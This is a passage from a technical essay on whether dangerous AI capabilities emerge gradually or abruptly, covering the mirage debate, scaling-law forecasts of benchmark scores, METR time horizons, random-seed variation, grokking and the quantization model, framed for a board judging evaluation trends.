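The rate of full success in a single attempt can also understate the danger. An attacker may be able to try many times. If attempts are independent and failed attempts have no consequences, a model with a 0.4 percent success rate has about a 98 percent chance of succeeding at least once in a thousand tries. Someone who can do the two or three steps that the model gets wrong also does not need a model that completes all 32.

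So the right metric depends on the threat. If a model must carry out an attack alone and undetected, full success on the first attempt may be the best measure. If a skilled criminal uses the model as an assistant, the share of steps completed may reflect the danger better, and it reaches a worrying level much earlier.

### Whether the steps are independent

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption is false but use it because the resulting curves resemble the published ones. The approximation may do little harm for answers of four or five digits, but small departures from independence can greatly change the result over dozens of steps.

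Researchers have since applied the idea to AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves. METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled human needs to do it, and summarises an agent's ability by its time horizon, the length of task it completes at a stated success rate. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a human would need. This is p^k with minutes in place of tokens. Doubling a task's length then squares the probability of success, so an agent that succeeds half the time on a one-hour task should succeed a quarter of the time on a two-hour one.

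The proposal fitted METR's data fairly well. It implies that the time horizon at 80 percent success is about 0.32 times the horizon at 50 percent. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, the two horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of about 0.25.

Ord dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026). An analysis by Gus Hamilton had found that for every model, the chance of failure per minute fell as the task went on. Agents therefore do better on very long tasks than a constant rate implies, and worse on short ones. The exact shape of the decline remained uncertain because two curves fitted the data about equally well, even though one gave a time horizon at 99 percent success that was a twentieth of the other's.

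The failure rate may not fall during a task. Ruiqi Zhao's *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) shows that the same pattern can appear when every task has a constant failure rate but some tasks are harder than others. Hard tasks produce most of the early failures, and the successes at longer lengths come mostly from easy tasks. Scores that record only whether the agent finished cannot distinguish this from a failure rate that falls during each task.

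Zhao then tested whether a step is equally hard wherever it appears. The task was a chain of small calculations, each using the previous result. An open model with 8 billion parameters did 100 chains eight times each at two lengths, 24 and 48 steps, and the first 24 steps were the same in both versions. The model got those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when it continued to step 48. The effect was larger in a second model, and much of it seemed to come from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. A company that measured the success rate of each step in short exercises and multiplied those rates together would have overestimated success on the long task.

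Earlier mistakes can also cause later ones. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models keep a running total of numbers that they looked up in a list. They then replaced parts of a model's earlier output with wrong answers. The more errors this history contained, the more new ones the model made. Larger models were also affected.

This effect was largely absent in models that reasoned before answering, and these models could also carry out far more steps at once. DeepSeek-V3 could not complete four steps without writing out its reasoning, while R1, the reasoning version of the same model, completed more than 100. A change in how a model works can therefore both raise p and remove the link between errors. A trend in step scores from the older kind of model would have been a poor guide to the newer kind.

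Dependence can also raise the chance of full success above p^k, which is the more worrying direction for a board. Suppose a model makes errors on 4 percent of steps on average. If the errors are spread evenly, it completes 27 percent of 32-step attempts. If it instead makes no errors in half the attempts and errors on 8 percent of steps in the other half, the average is still 4 percent, but it completes 53 percent of attempts. An agent that notices and corrects its mistakes will also succeed more often than p^k predicts, because a wrong step no longer ruins the attempt.

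### Finding a partial score for a dangerous ability

Arithmetic is a convenient case because everybody knows what the parts of an answer are and how they combine. For a dangerous ability, somebody has to choose the parts. A simulated network attack divides fairly naturally into steps, and testers can count how many a model completes. Help with a biological weapon is much harder to divide. Testers can score factual questions and written laboratory protocols, but they can't responsibly run the whole process to check how those scores relate to success. Deception may have no obvious steps.

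Even a good list of steps can mislead if the steps are not equally hard. Suppose a model does 31 steps of a 32-step attack with 99 percent reliability each and the remaining step with 1 percent reliability. It gets 96 percent of steps right on average, so the simple formula would predict 27 percent full success, but the real figure is 0.7 percent. If the next model learns the hard step as well as the others, full success rises from 0.7 to 72 percent, while the average rises by only 3 points, to 99 percent. The partial score would have improved smoothly but given little warning of the jump in full success.

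A testing team could avoid this by reporting each step separately, so that the board sees which one limits the model's performance. Whether the board gets any warning then depends on how the model learns that step. If it learns gradually, the board can see the step's score rising. If it learns suddenly, p^k can't explain the jump, because the formula assumes smooth improvement on each step. Wei and colleagues made a similar point in 2022 when they noted that a metric for final answers cannot explain a sudden improvement in the intermediate steps.

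Slides from a Stanford seminar, ReFORM Reading Group's *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2026), raise the same doubt more generally. Many abilities that people care about may not depend smoothly on the probability of each token, and the argument needs an underlying scaling law. The slides also raise the question of how the argument applies to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. Much of the recent progress in agents comes from such training, and a scaling law fitted to pretraining loss need not cover it.

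### What this means for the measurement premise

The mirage paper gives good reason to distrust a flat score. When a model fails every attempt at a long task, the board learns that full success is rare, but not that the model lacks the ability or that the next model will also fail. Using a continuous metric or running many more attempts can reveal growth that exact match hides. With either method, the measurement premise can hold for a task on which an ordinary test would have given no warning.

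Schaeffer was more hopeful in Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), saying of artificial general intelligence that "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming". The experiments do not support a claim that strong. To see an ability coming, somebody would have to choose the right metric before the ability arrived, and its trend would have to be predictable as well as smooth. A later paper, *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), attributes some of the difficulty of predicting multiple-choice scores to the probability that models assign to wrong answers.

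The director whose company scored 10, 22, 35 and 48 percent can already use this argument. Each score is the share of tasks a model finished, and a set of tasks usually includes short and long ones. The rise may have come almost entirely from the short tasks, with the long ones still at zero. Before projecting the trend to 80 percent, the director should ask for separate scores on the longest tasks, along with the number of attempts and the step at which each attempt failed.

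## Why a smooth score can still be hard to forecast

Even if each of those separate scores rises gently from model to model, it may be unsafe for the director to project them, because a smooth score is not always predictable. A score is smooth if a small increase in scale changes it only a little. It is predictable if someone who had only the smaller models could have forecast the next model's score within a margin stated beforehand. The extrapolation premise requires predictability, which is harder to get than smoothness.

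The invented company's four scores of 10, 22, 35 and 48 percent fit several smooth curves.

| Curve | Largest miss on the four scores | Fifth model | Time until 80 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line, rising 12.7 points per release | 0.4 points | 60.5% | 15 months |
| Odds of success double with each release, starting at 1 to 8 | 2 points | 67% | 12 months |
| S-curve that levels off at 60 percent | 0.8 points | 55% | Never |

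If the test has 100 tasks, luck can easily move a score by four or five points, so these results can't show which curve is right. The S-curve is also plausible, because scores would level off at 60 percent if the other tasks needed something that no model in the series could learn. The fifth model's score would help to distinguish the curves, but by then six months will have passed.

Researchers face the same choice with real data. *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons and dated the start of the slowdown to June 2025. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* uses that forecast as an example of predicting too early that a trend will flatten.

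### From loss to a multiple-choice answer

Developers can forecast pretraining loss well, so an obvious plan is to predict the next model's loss and convert it into a test score. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues looked for the place where this plan breaks down on multiple-choice tests. They followed the calculation one step at a time:

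1. Take the model's loss on the right answer to one question.
2. Turn it into a probability, exp(−loss). This is the probability of the right answer among everything the model could have written.
3. Ignore everything except the listed options. The right answer's share is its probability divided by the total probability of all the options.
4. Give 1 mark if the right answer has the largest share, and 0 otherwise.

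The researchers used five model families and twelve sets of questions. For each question, they measured the correlation between the result of each step and training computation across the models in a family, where 1 means perfect agreement. On ARC Challenge, a set of hard school science questions, about 90 percent of questions had a correlation above 0.75 at the first step. The second step keeps the models in the same order, so it did not change correlations based on rank. After the third step, only about 40 percent of questions had a correlation above 0.75, and the fourth step lowered the correlations again.

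Forecasting gets harder at the third step because that is where the wrong answers enter the calculation. Suppose a small model gives the right option a probability of 2 percent and the three wrong ones 1, 0.5 and 0.5 percent. The right option's share is 50 percent, so the model is marked correct. A larger model gives the right option 4 percent, but it gives one tempting wrong option 5 percent and the others 0.5 percent each. The right option's share is 40 percent, and the model is marked wrong. The probability of the right answer has doubled, as a scaling law might have predicted, but the score has fallen from 1 to 0.

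This example is invented, but Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues found that the probabilities of right and wrong options do tend to rise together as models grow. But even among questions where the right answer had the same probability, the probability of the wrong answers could differ by several orders of magnitude.

The researchers argue that these shifts don't cancel out over hundreds of questions, because a shift affects the mark only when a wrong option is strong enough to compete with the right one. But they measured individual questions, so the result doesn't show that a test's average score must be equally hard to predict.

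The Brier score, a continuous metric, followed computation no more closely here than the shares in step 3 did, because it too depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. The same score had made LaMDA's jumps disappear in the mirage paper, so a testing team can remove a jump by changing the metric and still be unable to forecast the score. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues suggest forecasting the probability of each wrong option on each question, but they leave open whether anyone can do this accurately.

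The finding applies most directly to multiple-choice tests, such as a test of knowledge about dangerous pathogens. An agent attacking a network doesn't choose from a list of options, so the same calculation doesn't apply to its score.

### How often the trend holds

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, went back to 46 tasks from an earlier study and asked how many followed a simple law. They counted a task as predictable if its scores stayed close to

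score = a·exp(c·x) + b

where x measures the model's average error on a fixed sample of text, and a, b and c are constants fitted to the task. Only 18 tasks, or 39 percent, did. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, changed direction, scattered widely, showed no trend or followed a "breakthrough" pattern.

The breakthrough tasks followed an S-curve, which is smooth. Someone who saw only its flat early part would have little basis for forecasting the rest, because many different S-curves begin that way. So the 39 percent measures only the share of tasks in one study that fitted one convenient formula, not the share of abilities that grow gradually.

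Small changes in method also altered the trends. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared two groups of models trained on different collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama. One task was to choose the most sensible ending for a short passage. The researchers kept the models and their answers the same and changed only the text used to measure the models' error. When they measured error on ordinary web text, both groups followed the same curve. When they measured it on computer code, the C4 models seemed much better at the task than RedPajama models with the same error. On another task, changing the text reversed which group seemed better.

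The researchers also compared ten tasks that two projects had both used. On a set of common-sense questions, one project's scores changed direction as models improved, while the other's followed a clean trend. The projects differed in several details, including the number of answer options. On a set of yes-or-no questions, one project's models were too similar to each other to show a trend, but a trend appeared in the other project, whose models covered a wider range.

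A board could easily run into both problems. If four releases differ little in scale, the score may stay flat even if the ability improves with scale. Changing the prompts or the answer format between releases can also create a trend or hide one. Lourie, Hu and Cho limit their conclusion to current practice and expect that better methods may overcome some of these difficulties.

### Forecasts that worked

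The best-known success is OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's programming results. The law it used was

−mean of log(pass rate) = α·C^(−k)

where C is training computation, and α and k are positive constants. As C grows, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero and the pass rate approaches 100 percent. The forecast covered at least a thousandfold increase in computation, far more than a director normally has to consider between two releases.

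However, two models can have the same mean logarithm but different average pass rates, and the pass rate is what a user sees. A model that solves one problem 90 percent of the time and another 10 percent of the time has an average pass rate of 50 percent. A model that solves both 30 percent of the time has the same mean logarithm, but its average pass rate is 30 percent. OpenAI also noted that performance on a single problem sometimes got worse with scale, even though the average over many problems followed the law. A company worried about one particular attack could not rely on the average.

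Later work has shown that researchers can forecast the ordinary score too. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, ran 130 training experiments at Apple, with models of up to 17 billion parameters, and tested them on twelve benchmarks. They skipped the loss entirely and fitted

−log(score) = A/C^α

directly to each benchmark, after adjusting multiple-choice scores for guessing. From the smaller runs they predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much computation. The average error was about 2 percentage points. The largest was 5.6 points, on school mathematics problems.

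In a separate comparison, predicting the loss first and then converting it into a score gave average errors about three times as large as predicting the score directly. Krajewski and colleagues think this is because errors in predicting the loss carry over into the conversion.

These results are strong evidence against the view that test scores are unpredictable in general. If a dangerous-capability score behaved this way, a board could reasonably rely on a projection one release ahead. But the researchers used only runs that scored at least 5 points above chance, and found that forecasts became reliable only above a certain scale, which differed from task to task. They also kept the mix of training data fixed, and when they trained models on C4 alone, scores on code and mathematics fell to about chance. They tested models straight after pretraining, before the later training that produces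 a finished product.

Krajewski and colleagues reported how large their errors turned out to be, but they did not calculate a margin of error in advance. The director needs that margin, and it is especially important for the extrapolation premise.

A close fit to past scores doesn't establish a forecast's margin of error. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) fitted curves to one model's scores from the first 80,000 training steps and used them to predict its score after 1.4 million. On the passage-ending task, every curve explained more than 90 percent of the variation in the early scores. The curve based on loss still missed the final score by 9 points, while one based on a measure designed for that task missed by 0.3.

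### When the early scores are close to zero

All these methods work poorly if the smaller models almost never succeed. PassUntil repeats each problem until the model solves it, which can take an enormous number of attempts.

van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, show how badly an ordinary fit can fail here. They used two small models from the Qwen2.5 family to predict how a model with 32 billion parameters would do on competition mathematics. The standard curve predicted a score close to 100 percent, but the real one was 12 percent. Both of the known scores were near zero, so they barely limited how steep the curve could be.

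Their solution was to give the models hints. For example, they showed a model the first part of a worked solution, or the whole solution with some words hidden. With enough help, even weak models solved some problems, and their scores rose smoothly as the hints grew. The researchers then fitted a single S-curve in which scale and hints both raise the score. Its central part has the form

σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

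Here C is the logarithm of the model's scale, H is the amount of help, and the βs are fitted constants. Setting H to zero gives a forecast of a larger model's real score. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the forecast was off by 3 points. Across all the model families and benchmarks tested, the median error fell from 21 points to 4.3.

In another test, they predicted a score of 25.9 percent on school mathematics problems to within 3 points, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation. That accuracy depended on repeating the small training runs with different random seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices in a run. With only one seed for each scale, the average error across a set of such forecasts rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points.

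The method is promising but untested for dangerous capabilities. Van Adrichem and colleagues did not try it on safety evaluations, but they suggest that testers could replay part of a successful attack and let the model continue from there. Learning more from each attempt would help, since they estimate that one attempt at AISI's cyber range costs $3,000 to $5,000. But hints require a known solution, and nobody can responsibly produce one for some of the most dangerous tasks.

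### How far small experiments reach

Developers may also miss a trend because they trained the small models badly. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, studied pretraining loss in models with as few as 4 million parameters. Before each run, developers choose settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step. When the researchers tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each scale, they could not see a reliable scaling law. With 64 combinations the law was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate.

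Larger models were less sensitive to these settings. The share of combinations of settings that came close to the best result rose from 8 percent at 4 million parameters to 28 percent at 134 million. So a company that compares carelessly trained small models with a carefully trained large one may see a jump that comes partly from the difference in training.

Even with careful tuning, long-range forecasts were unreliable. The laws remained accurate over roughly a tenfold increase in model size. Beyond that, estimates from separate samples of 128 runs increasingly disagreed, although they had agreed closely near the data. The main cause was uncertainty about E in the Chinchilla formula, the loss that would remain even for a perfect predictor. E largely determines the forecast for a very large model, but small models' losses are so far above it that they provide little information about its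 value.

The assumption about E could even change the conclusion. Lourie, Cho and colleagues compared two ways of arranging the layers in a network. When they let each design have its own E, one seemed to eventually overtake the other at scales they had not tested, but it stayed behind when they assumed the same E for both.

Models with the same pretraining loss tend to have the same abilities, but only if their training data are the same. A company that improves its data between releases can't assume that its old way of converting a loss forecast into a hacking score still works.

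### Which units the vertical axis uses

Even perfect scores would not settle what counts as a jump. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that AI capability has no agreed interval scale, one on which each unit always represents the same amount. Celsius is an interval scale because the step from 10 to 11 degrees is the same size as the step from 30 to 31. Someone who scores 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test is probably better at mathematics than someone who scores 4, but not necessarily 50 percent better. Test scores can usually rank models without showing how far apart they are.

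METR's time horizons show how much the units can matter. Lewis found that each additional 6 percentage points on METR's set of tasks corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon. A steady rise in the share of tasks solved therefore becomes exponential growth when measured in hours.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes at 50 percent success, and Opus 4.6 had one of 719 minutes. That increase of 426 minutes was larger than the entire gain from the first computer to Opus 4.5. But the same increase was only about 1.3 doublings, compared with about eight to get from one minute to 293.

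The choice of tasks can also change the shape of a trend. METR's set combines very short tasks with longer ones, and progress appears to speed up around the point where models move on to the longer ones. Lewis suggests that the move to longer tasks may explain an apparent acceleration in 2024, because those tasks may separate models more sharply.

If Lewis is right, people can't tell from a graph alone whether an ability grew sharply. Changing the units can make a steep rise look gentle, but it can't reorder the models or add models with partial ability if the ability goes from completely absent to fully present. The argument therefore weakens claims about steepness and acceleration more than it weakens the premise of gradual change.

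The best reply is that a board doesn't need a general scale of capability. It can define the threshold as a concrete task, such as taking over a particular kind of defended network, with a stated success rate and budget. Whether a model meets that standard doesn't depend on the units used to measure general progress. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* similarly recommends tracking important milestones directly instead of combining them into one number. Lewis also advises replacing broad questions about AI with specific ones where possible.

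The choice of axis affects the forecast of when a model will cross the invented company's 80 percent threshold, though not whether a given model has already crossed it. A straight line drawn in percentage points reaches 80 percent in fifteen months, while one drawn on an axis where each doubling of the odds takes up the same space reaches it in twelve. An analyst still has to choose an axis, and the best reason to choose one is that it has predicted earlier models' scores well.

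## Abrupt learning that continuous metrics still show

Schaeffer and colleagues argued that the 2022 jumps came from all-or-nothing scoring. If so, the jumps should disappear when researchers score the same models on a continuous metric, and some did. But several teams have since found abilities that still appear abruptly, and their experiments test the premise of gradual change more directly than the 2022 graphs could.

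### Scores that stay at chance until the loss is low enough

Du, Zeng and colleagues, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared test scores with pretraining loss instead of model size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text. They saved a copy of each model, called a checkpoint, about every 43 billion tokens and tested the checkpoints on twelve sets of questions. Models of different sizes got about the same scores when they had the same loss.

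On eight of the twelve sets, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. The other four were exam questions and school mathematics problems, each in English and in Chinese. On these, all three models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then their scores began to climb.

The researchers rescored the exam questions with two continuous metrics. The probability of the right option turned upwards at the same loss. The Brier score had been improving before that point, but Du and colleagues explain that the models were only becoming less overconfident, not better at the exams. On a question with four options, the Brier score adds up the squared errors for all four, so lower is better. A model that always puts its whole probability on option A gets 1.5 on average, and one that always gives each option 25 percent gets 0.75, though neither uses any knowledge of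 the questions. Until the loss reached 2.2, the models did no better than 0.75.

Du and colleagues suspect that the same thing happened in the mirage paper. They calculate that only the largest model beat an even spread of probability on the four tasks the mirage paper rescored this way. They had to guess how Schaeffer and colleagues scaled the metric, so their calculation weakens the mirage paper's result but doesn't overturn it.

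The pattern fits a simple formula:

score = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise

Here L is the pretraining loss, η is the threshold, and f(L) rises as the loss falls. The score counts only performance above guessing. A developer who knows η can use a scaling law to work out how large a model must be to have the ability. But the flat part of the curve contains no information about η. Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models, with up to 6 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens, and all of them scored close to guessing on the four difficult sets. From those results, an analyst could not have told whether scores would start to rise at a loss of 2.2, at 2.0 or never.

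Even a good guess at η may not be good enough. With a fixed amount of training data, the model size at which the ability appears is proportional to

(η − L∞)^(−1/α)

where L∞ is the loss of an unlimited model and α is the exponent in the scaling law. Suppose L∞ is 1.7 and α is 0.34, the Chinchilla value. If a developer expects the ability at a loss of 2.2 and it really appears at 2.1, the model that first has it will be almost twice as large as expected. A company also can't simply borrow a threshold from a competitor that uses different training data or divides text into tokens differently.

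These results challenge the premise that scores can be extrapolated more than the premise that change is gradual. Once the scores rose above chance, they climbed gradually, so a company that tested its checkpoints often would have seen models with partial ability. But it could not have forecast the start of the climb from the flat scores before it.

### The same model trained hundreds of times

Scaling studies usually train one model of each size, which hides how much the results depend on chance. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao and colleagues trained small language models repeatedly, changing only the random seed, with 250 seeds for a counting task and 200 for addition. The addition models were trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested on 40-digit numbers.

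At many sizes the results were bimodal. Some runs learned a method that worked on the longer sums and others largely failed, although they had the same design and the same kind of training data. A graph based on one model of each size could therefore look very different depending on the random seed. On the counting task, seed 93 gave a flat line and then a leap, while seed 205 gave a fairly steady rise.

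Exact match on a 40-digit sum is a strict metric, so Zhao and colleagues also used a continuous one, the model's largest loss on any single token of the answer. The runs still fell into two clusters.

The researchers then counted the runs that got more than 20 percent of the long sums right. For the most part, the share of such runs grew gradually with model size, and so did their average score. The most common result, which is what somebody training a single model would probably see, leapt from low to high. The average over all runs is

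average score = p·s + (1 − p)·f

where p is the chance that a run succeeds, s is the average score of successful runs and f is the average score of failed ones. Both p and s can change smoothly even though every individual run either has the skill or lacks it.

The one real break came at a minimum model size. Models with too few layers, or too few of the components that select relevant earlier text, never learned to do the longer sums. Just above that minimum, a cluster of runs succeeded, without a stage in which all the runs were slightly better. Most runs succeeded only at sizes well above the minimum, so the size at which a typical model's performance jumped was not the smallest size that could learn the skill.

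Training large models from scratch hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues took two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and reset their last attention layer and output layer to random values. They then trained each model further on mixtures of news text and MMLU exam questions, using 80 different resets for each mixture.

| Model | Share of exam questions in the training data | Scores over 80 runs |
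|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 5% | Mostly near 0% |
| 0.5 billion parameters | 10% | One cluster near 0%, another at 25% or more |
| 0.5 billion parameters | Over 20% | All around 25% or more |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 10% | All around 25% or more |

The two clusters remained when the researchers measured loss on the answers. In a statistical test, the chance of such a pattern arising from a single cluster was below 1 in 1,000. Loss on the general training text formed one smooth cluster, so the split was specific to the exam.

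Guessing among four options gives 25 percent, so the jump between the clusters mainly reflects whether the model had learned to answer with a valid option, not how much law or chemistry it knew. The 80 runs were also less independent than 80 models trained from scratch, because the resets left most of each model intact.

The results still conflict with both sides of the debate. The jumps remained under a continuous metric, although the mirage argument implies that they should disappear. Two models of the same size could also fall on opposite sides of a jump, so the skills did not appear at one particular size, contrary to what the 2022 graphs suggest. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a forecaster has to predict both the chance that a run succeeds and how well a successful run performs.

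A company usually gets one random draw per release. Suppose the chance of learning a dangerous skill is 5, 20, 50 and 80 percent in four successive models, and the outcomes are independent. The skill is most likely to appear first in the third model, but there is a 24 percent chance that it appears by the second and a 38 percent chance that none of the first three has it. The company could also retrain its current model with a new random seed and get an ability that the old version lacked. A board can therefore infer rather little about the next model from a clean test result on the current one.

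Small models could give some warning if the company trained enough of them. If 5 percent of small runs learn the skill, ten runs have only a 40 percent chance of producing at least one success, while 60 runs have a 95 percent chance. This works only if the small models are large enough to learn the skill.

A third experiment suggests that larger models can be less likely than smaller ones to learn a skill only partly. The models had to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" The training examples fitted two rules, one based on grammar and one on word order, and the test showed which rule a model had learned. Models with three layers mostly scored around 70 percent. Most models with six layers scored 100 percent, and some scored zero. If a dangerous skill behaved like this, intermediate scores from small models would not reliably predict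 the score of any single large model.

### What changes inside the model

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the moment in training when a skill appears in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. They used Pythia, a family of open models with many saved checkpoints, and examined ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. In one test, the model read the numbers from 1 to 9, then 1 to 8, and had to continue with 9.

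All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned this, but some of the smaller ones never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, though the timing varied widely between seeds. The probability of the right token stayed very small for a long time, then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next. Checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000, so the change took less than 1 percent of training.

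Probability is a continuous metric, but it is not very sensitive near zero. Log probability would be a stricter test of whether the model had made no progress.

Baherwani and colleagues also found out what had changed. Pythia models are transformers, the standard design for language models, which contain components called attention heads. Each head determines which earlier tokens the model draws on at a given point. The researchers tested the heads as follows:

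1. Take the first checkpoint that has the skill and the checkpoint just before it.
2. Give both the same prompt, and record where each head in the later checkpoint directs its attention.
3. Run the earlier checkpoint again, but make one head use the later checkpoint's attention pattern. Measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.
4. After trying every head, patch the most influential ones together, up to 16 of them.

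Patching closed most of the gap between the two checkpoints. In the list task, one of the important heads had learned to attend to the previous token and another had learned to copy, and the model needed both. The earlier checkpoint could already do the rest of the task. The method gave similar results on three other tasks, including continuing a numbered list and predicting which of two named people a sentence would mention next.

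So a model that almost always fails may be missing only one small component. But the patch gives no advance warning, because the attention pattern came from a checkpoint that already had the skill.

In two artificial puzzles, most of the difficulty lay in finding which inputs mattered, which may help explain why learning is so sudden. In the first, each output bit depended on 3 of 16 input bits, and the model had to discover which. The loss stayed flat for long stretches and dropped whenever some attention heads found the right inputs for another output bit. When the researchers nudged the heads towards the right inputs, the model learned smoothly and almost at once. In the second puzzle, the loss fell gradually when inputs were short, but with longer inputs it stayed flat for a long time and then dropped. With the longest inputs, models made no progress in 10,000 steps without the same nudge.

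### Grokking

Grokking is a related effect. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small networks on artificial data and found that some went from chance to perfect performance on new examples long after memorising the training examples. The training loss had already settled when performance on new examples jumped, whereas in Baherwani and colleagues' puzzles the training loss itself dropped suddenly.

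*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) analysed networks that had learned modular addition, the kind used to add hours on a clock. The networks had learned to treat addition as rotation around a circle. Knowing this, the researchers could measure how much of the method was present at earlier points in training. The method had developed gradually while the test score stayed flat, and afterwards the network lost the parts that stored memorised answers.

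The ability grew gradually here, although the usual test score didn't show it. A company that could measure its models' internal workings might therefore get a warning that no test score would give. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that researchers usually derive such measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. No finished mechanism exists for a dangerous ability that no model yet has.

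Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, examined ten checkpoints of a larger language model, with 7 billion parameters. They found delayed improvement on separate groups of questions at different times, but no leap on all groups at once. Mathematics and programming improved only after the model had memorised many more training examples than common-sense questions required. The lack of a general leap is more informative than the leaps within groups, which are weak evidence because Li and colleagues grouped questions by when the model began to answer them consistently. That grouping would tend to produce a leap in each group anyway.

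### How far the small experiments reach

None of these experiments shows that a frontier model will suddenly learn to attack a power company. The clearest jumps come from the narrowest tasks. Baherwani and colleagues used models with fewer than a billion parameters and tasks a child could do, and Zhao and colleagues' largest model had 1.5 billion parameters. Du and colleagues tested models of up to 32 billion parameters on realistic exams, but they found that performance started to improve late and then rose gradually, and they caution that larger models may have no further tipping points.

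The tests in the attention study were even narrower, because each used a single prompt. Baherwani and colleagues chose this design partly because models learned different examples of the same task at different points in training. In the largest models, the most influential attention heads for two examples of the copying task overlapped by 23 percent on average, compared with about 5 percent for heads chosen at random. Because the examples relied only partly on the same heads, the average score over a hundred prompts would probably rise more gradually than the score on any one of them.

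The timing of a jump can also depend on the training data. In a preliminary experiment with four seeds, the same team trained models briefly on artificial sequences before ordinary text, and one of the skills appeared earlier. Frontier models go through considerable training after pretraining, and these studies don't show whether it makes jumps more or less common.

Training a frontier model 80 times would show whether its hacking scores fall into two clusters, but no company could afford it. The small experiments show that abrupt learning happens and can still appear on a continuous metric. How common it is among the abilities boards worry about depends largely on how those abilities are built from smaller skills.

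### Whether many small jumps average out

A smooth total can consist entirely of jumps. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, suppose that predicting text requires a long list of separate skills, which they call quanta. A model either has a skill or lacks it, and training produces the most frequently useful skills first. Suppose also that the skill in position k on the list helps with a share of the text proportional to k^(−(α+1)). A model that has learned the first n skills then has a loss of approximately

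L = L∞ + c/n^α

where L∞ is the loss of a model with every skill, and c and α are constants. The second term comes from text that needs skills further down the list. It shrinks smoothly because each new skill is rarer than the last and makes only a small difference. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to model size, and the formula has the same shape as the parameter term in the Chinchilla law.

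Michaud and colleagues measured α at about 0.083 in the Pythia models. With that value, the 10,000th skill on the list would help predict about 4 tokens in every million, too few for the loss to change noticeably when a model learns it.

"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" uses an artificial example with 500 puzzles, some much more common than others. As the amount of data or the size of the network increased, the average loss fell smoothly, while individual puzzles went from unsolved to solved at different scales. The paper also tracks the loss on single tokens of real language across Pythia models of different sizes. For a few tokens the loss fell in one sharp drop, but for most it fell at several sizes. According to the paper, those tokens depend on several skills.

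Other work partly supports this. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, grouped training examples by when the model improved on them. In a model learning three-digit addition, this separated the digit positions. When they also tracked the direction in which the parameters were moving, they could pick out the skill of carrying a digit. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) describes a language model whose overall loss fell smoothly while its performance on phrases changed abruptly.

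Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is that everything a model learns comes in separate pieces. Many abilities may grow gradually. The team also did not repeat its measurements with several random seeds, so some of the sharp drops could be noise. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives a similar spread of common and rare subtasks from a different theory, but in that theory networks learn many of these subtasks gradually and in parallel.

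If jumps do occur, a broad test can still rise predictably. Suppose a test gives equal weight to m independent skills, and a model has learned each with probability p. Between one training run and another, the score will typically differ from its average by

√(p(1 − p)/m)

If a model has an independent 50 percent chance of having learned each skill, the standard deviation of its score is 50 percentage points on a test of one skill and 5 points on a test of a hundred. A board could therefore reasonably rely on the trend in a broad hacking score even if luck decided every skill in it. The same reasoning would explain why scores on some BIG-bench tasks rose steadily and others jumped. In Michaud and colleagues' model, scores on a task rise steadily if the model learns the skills it needs at widely spaced points, and jump if the task needs only one skill or several learned close together.

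Averaging smooths out jumps much less when skills depend on one another. The reset Qwen models could not score on any exam question, whatever they knew, until they learned to give a valid answer, so the average over a hundred questions could jump as abruptly as the score on one. In a hacking test, the shared requirement might be using a command line correctly or keeping track of a long task.

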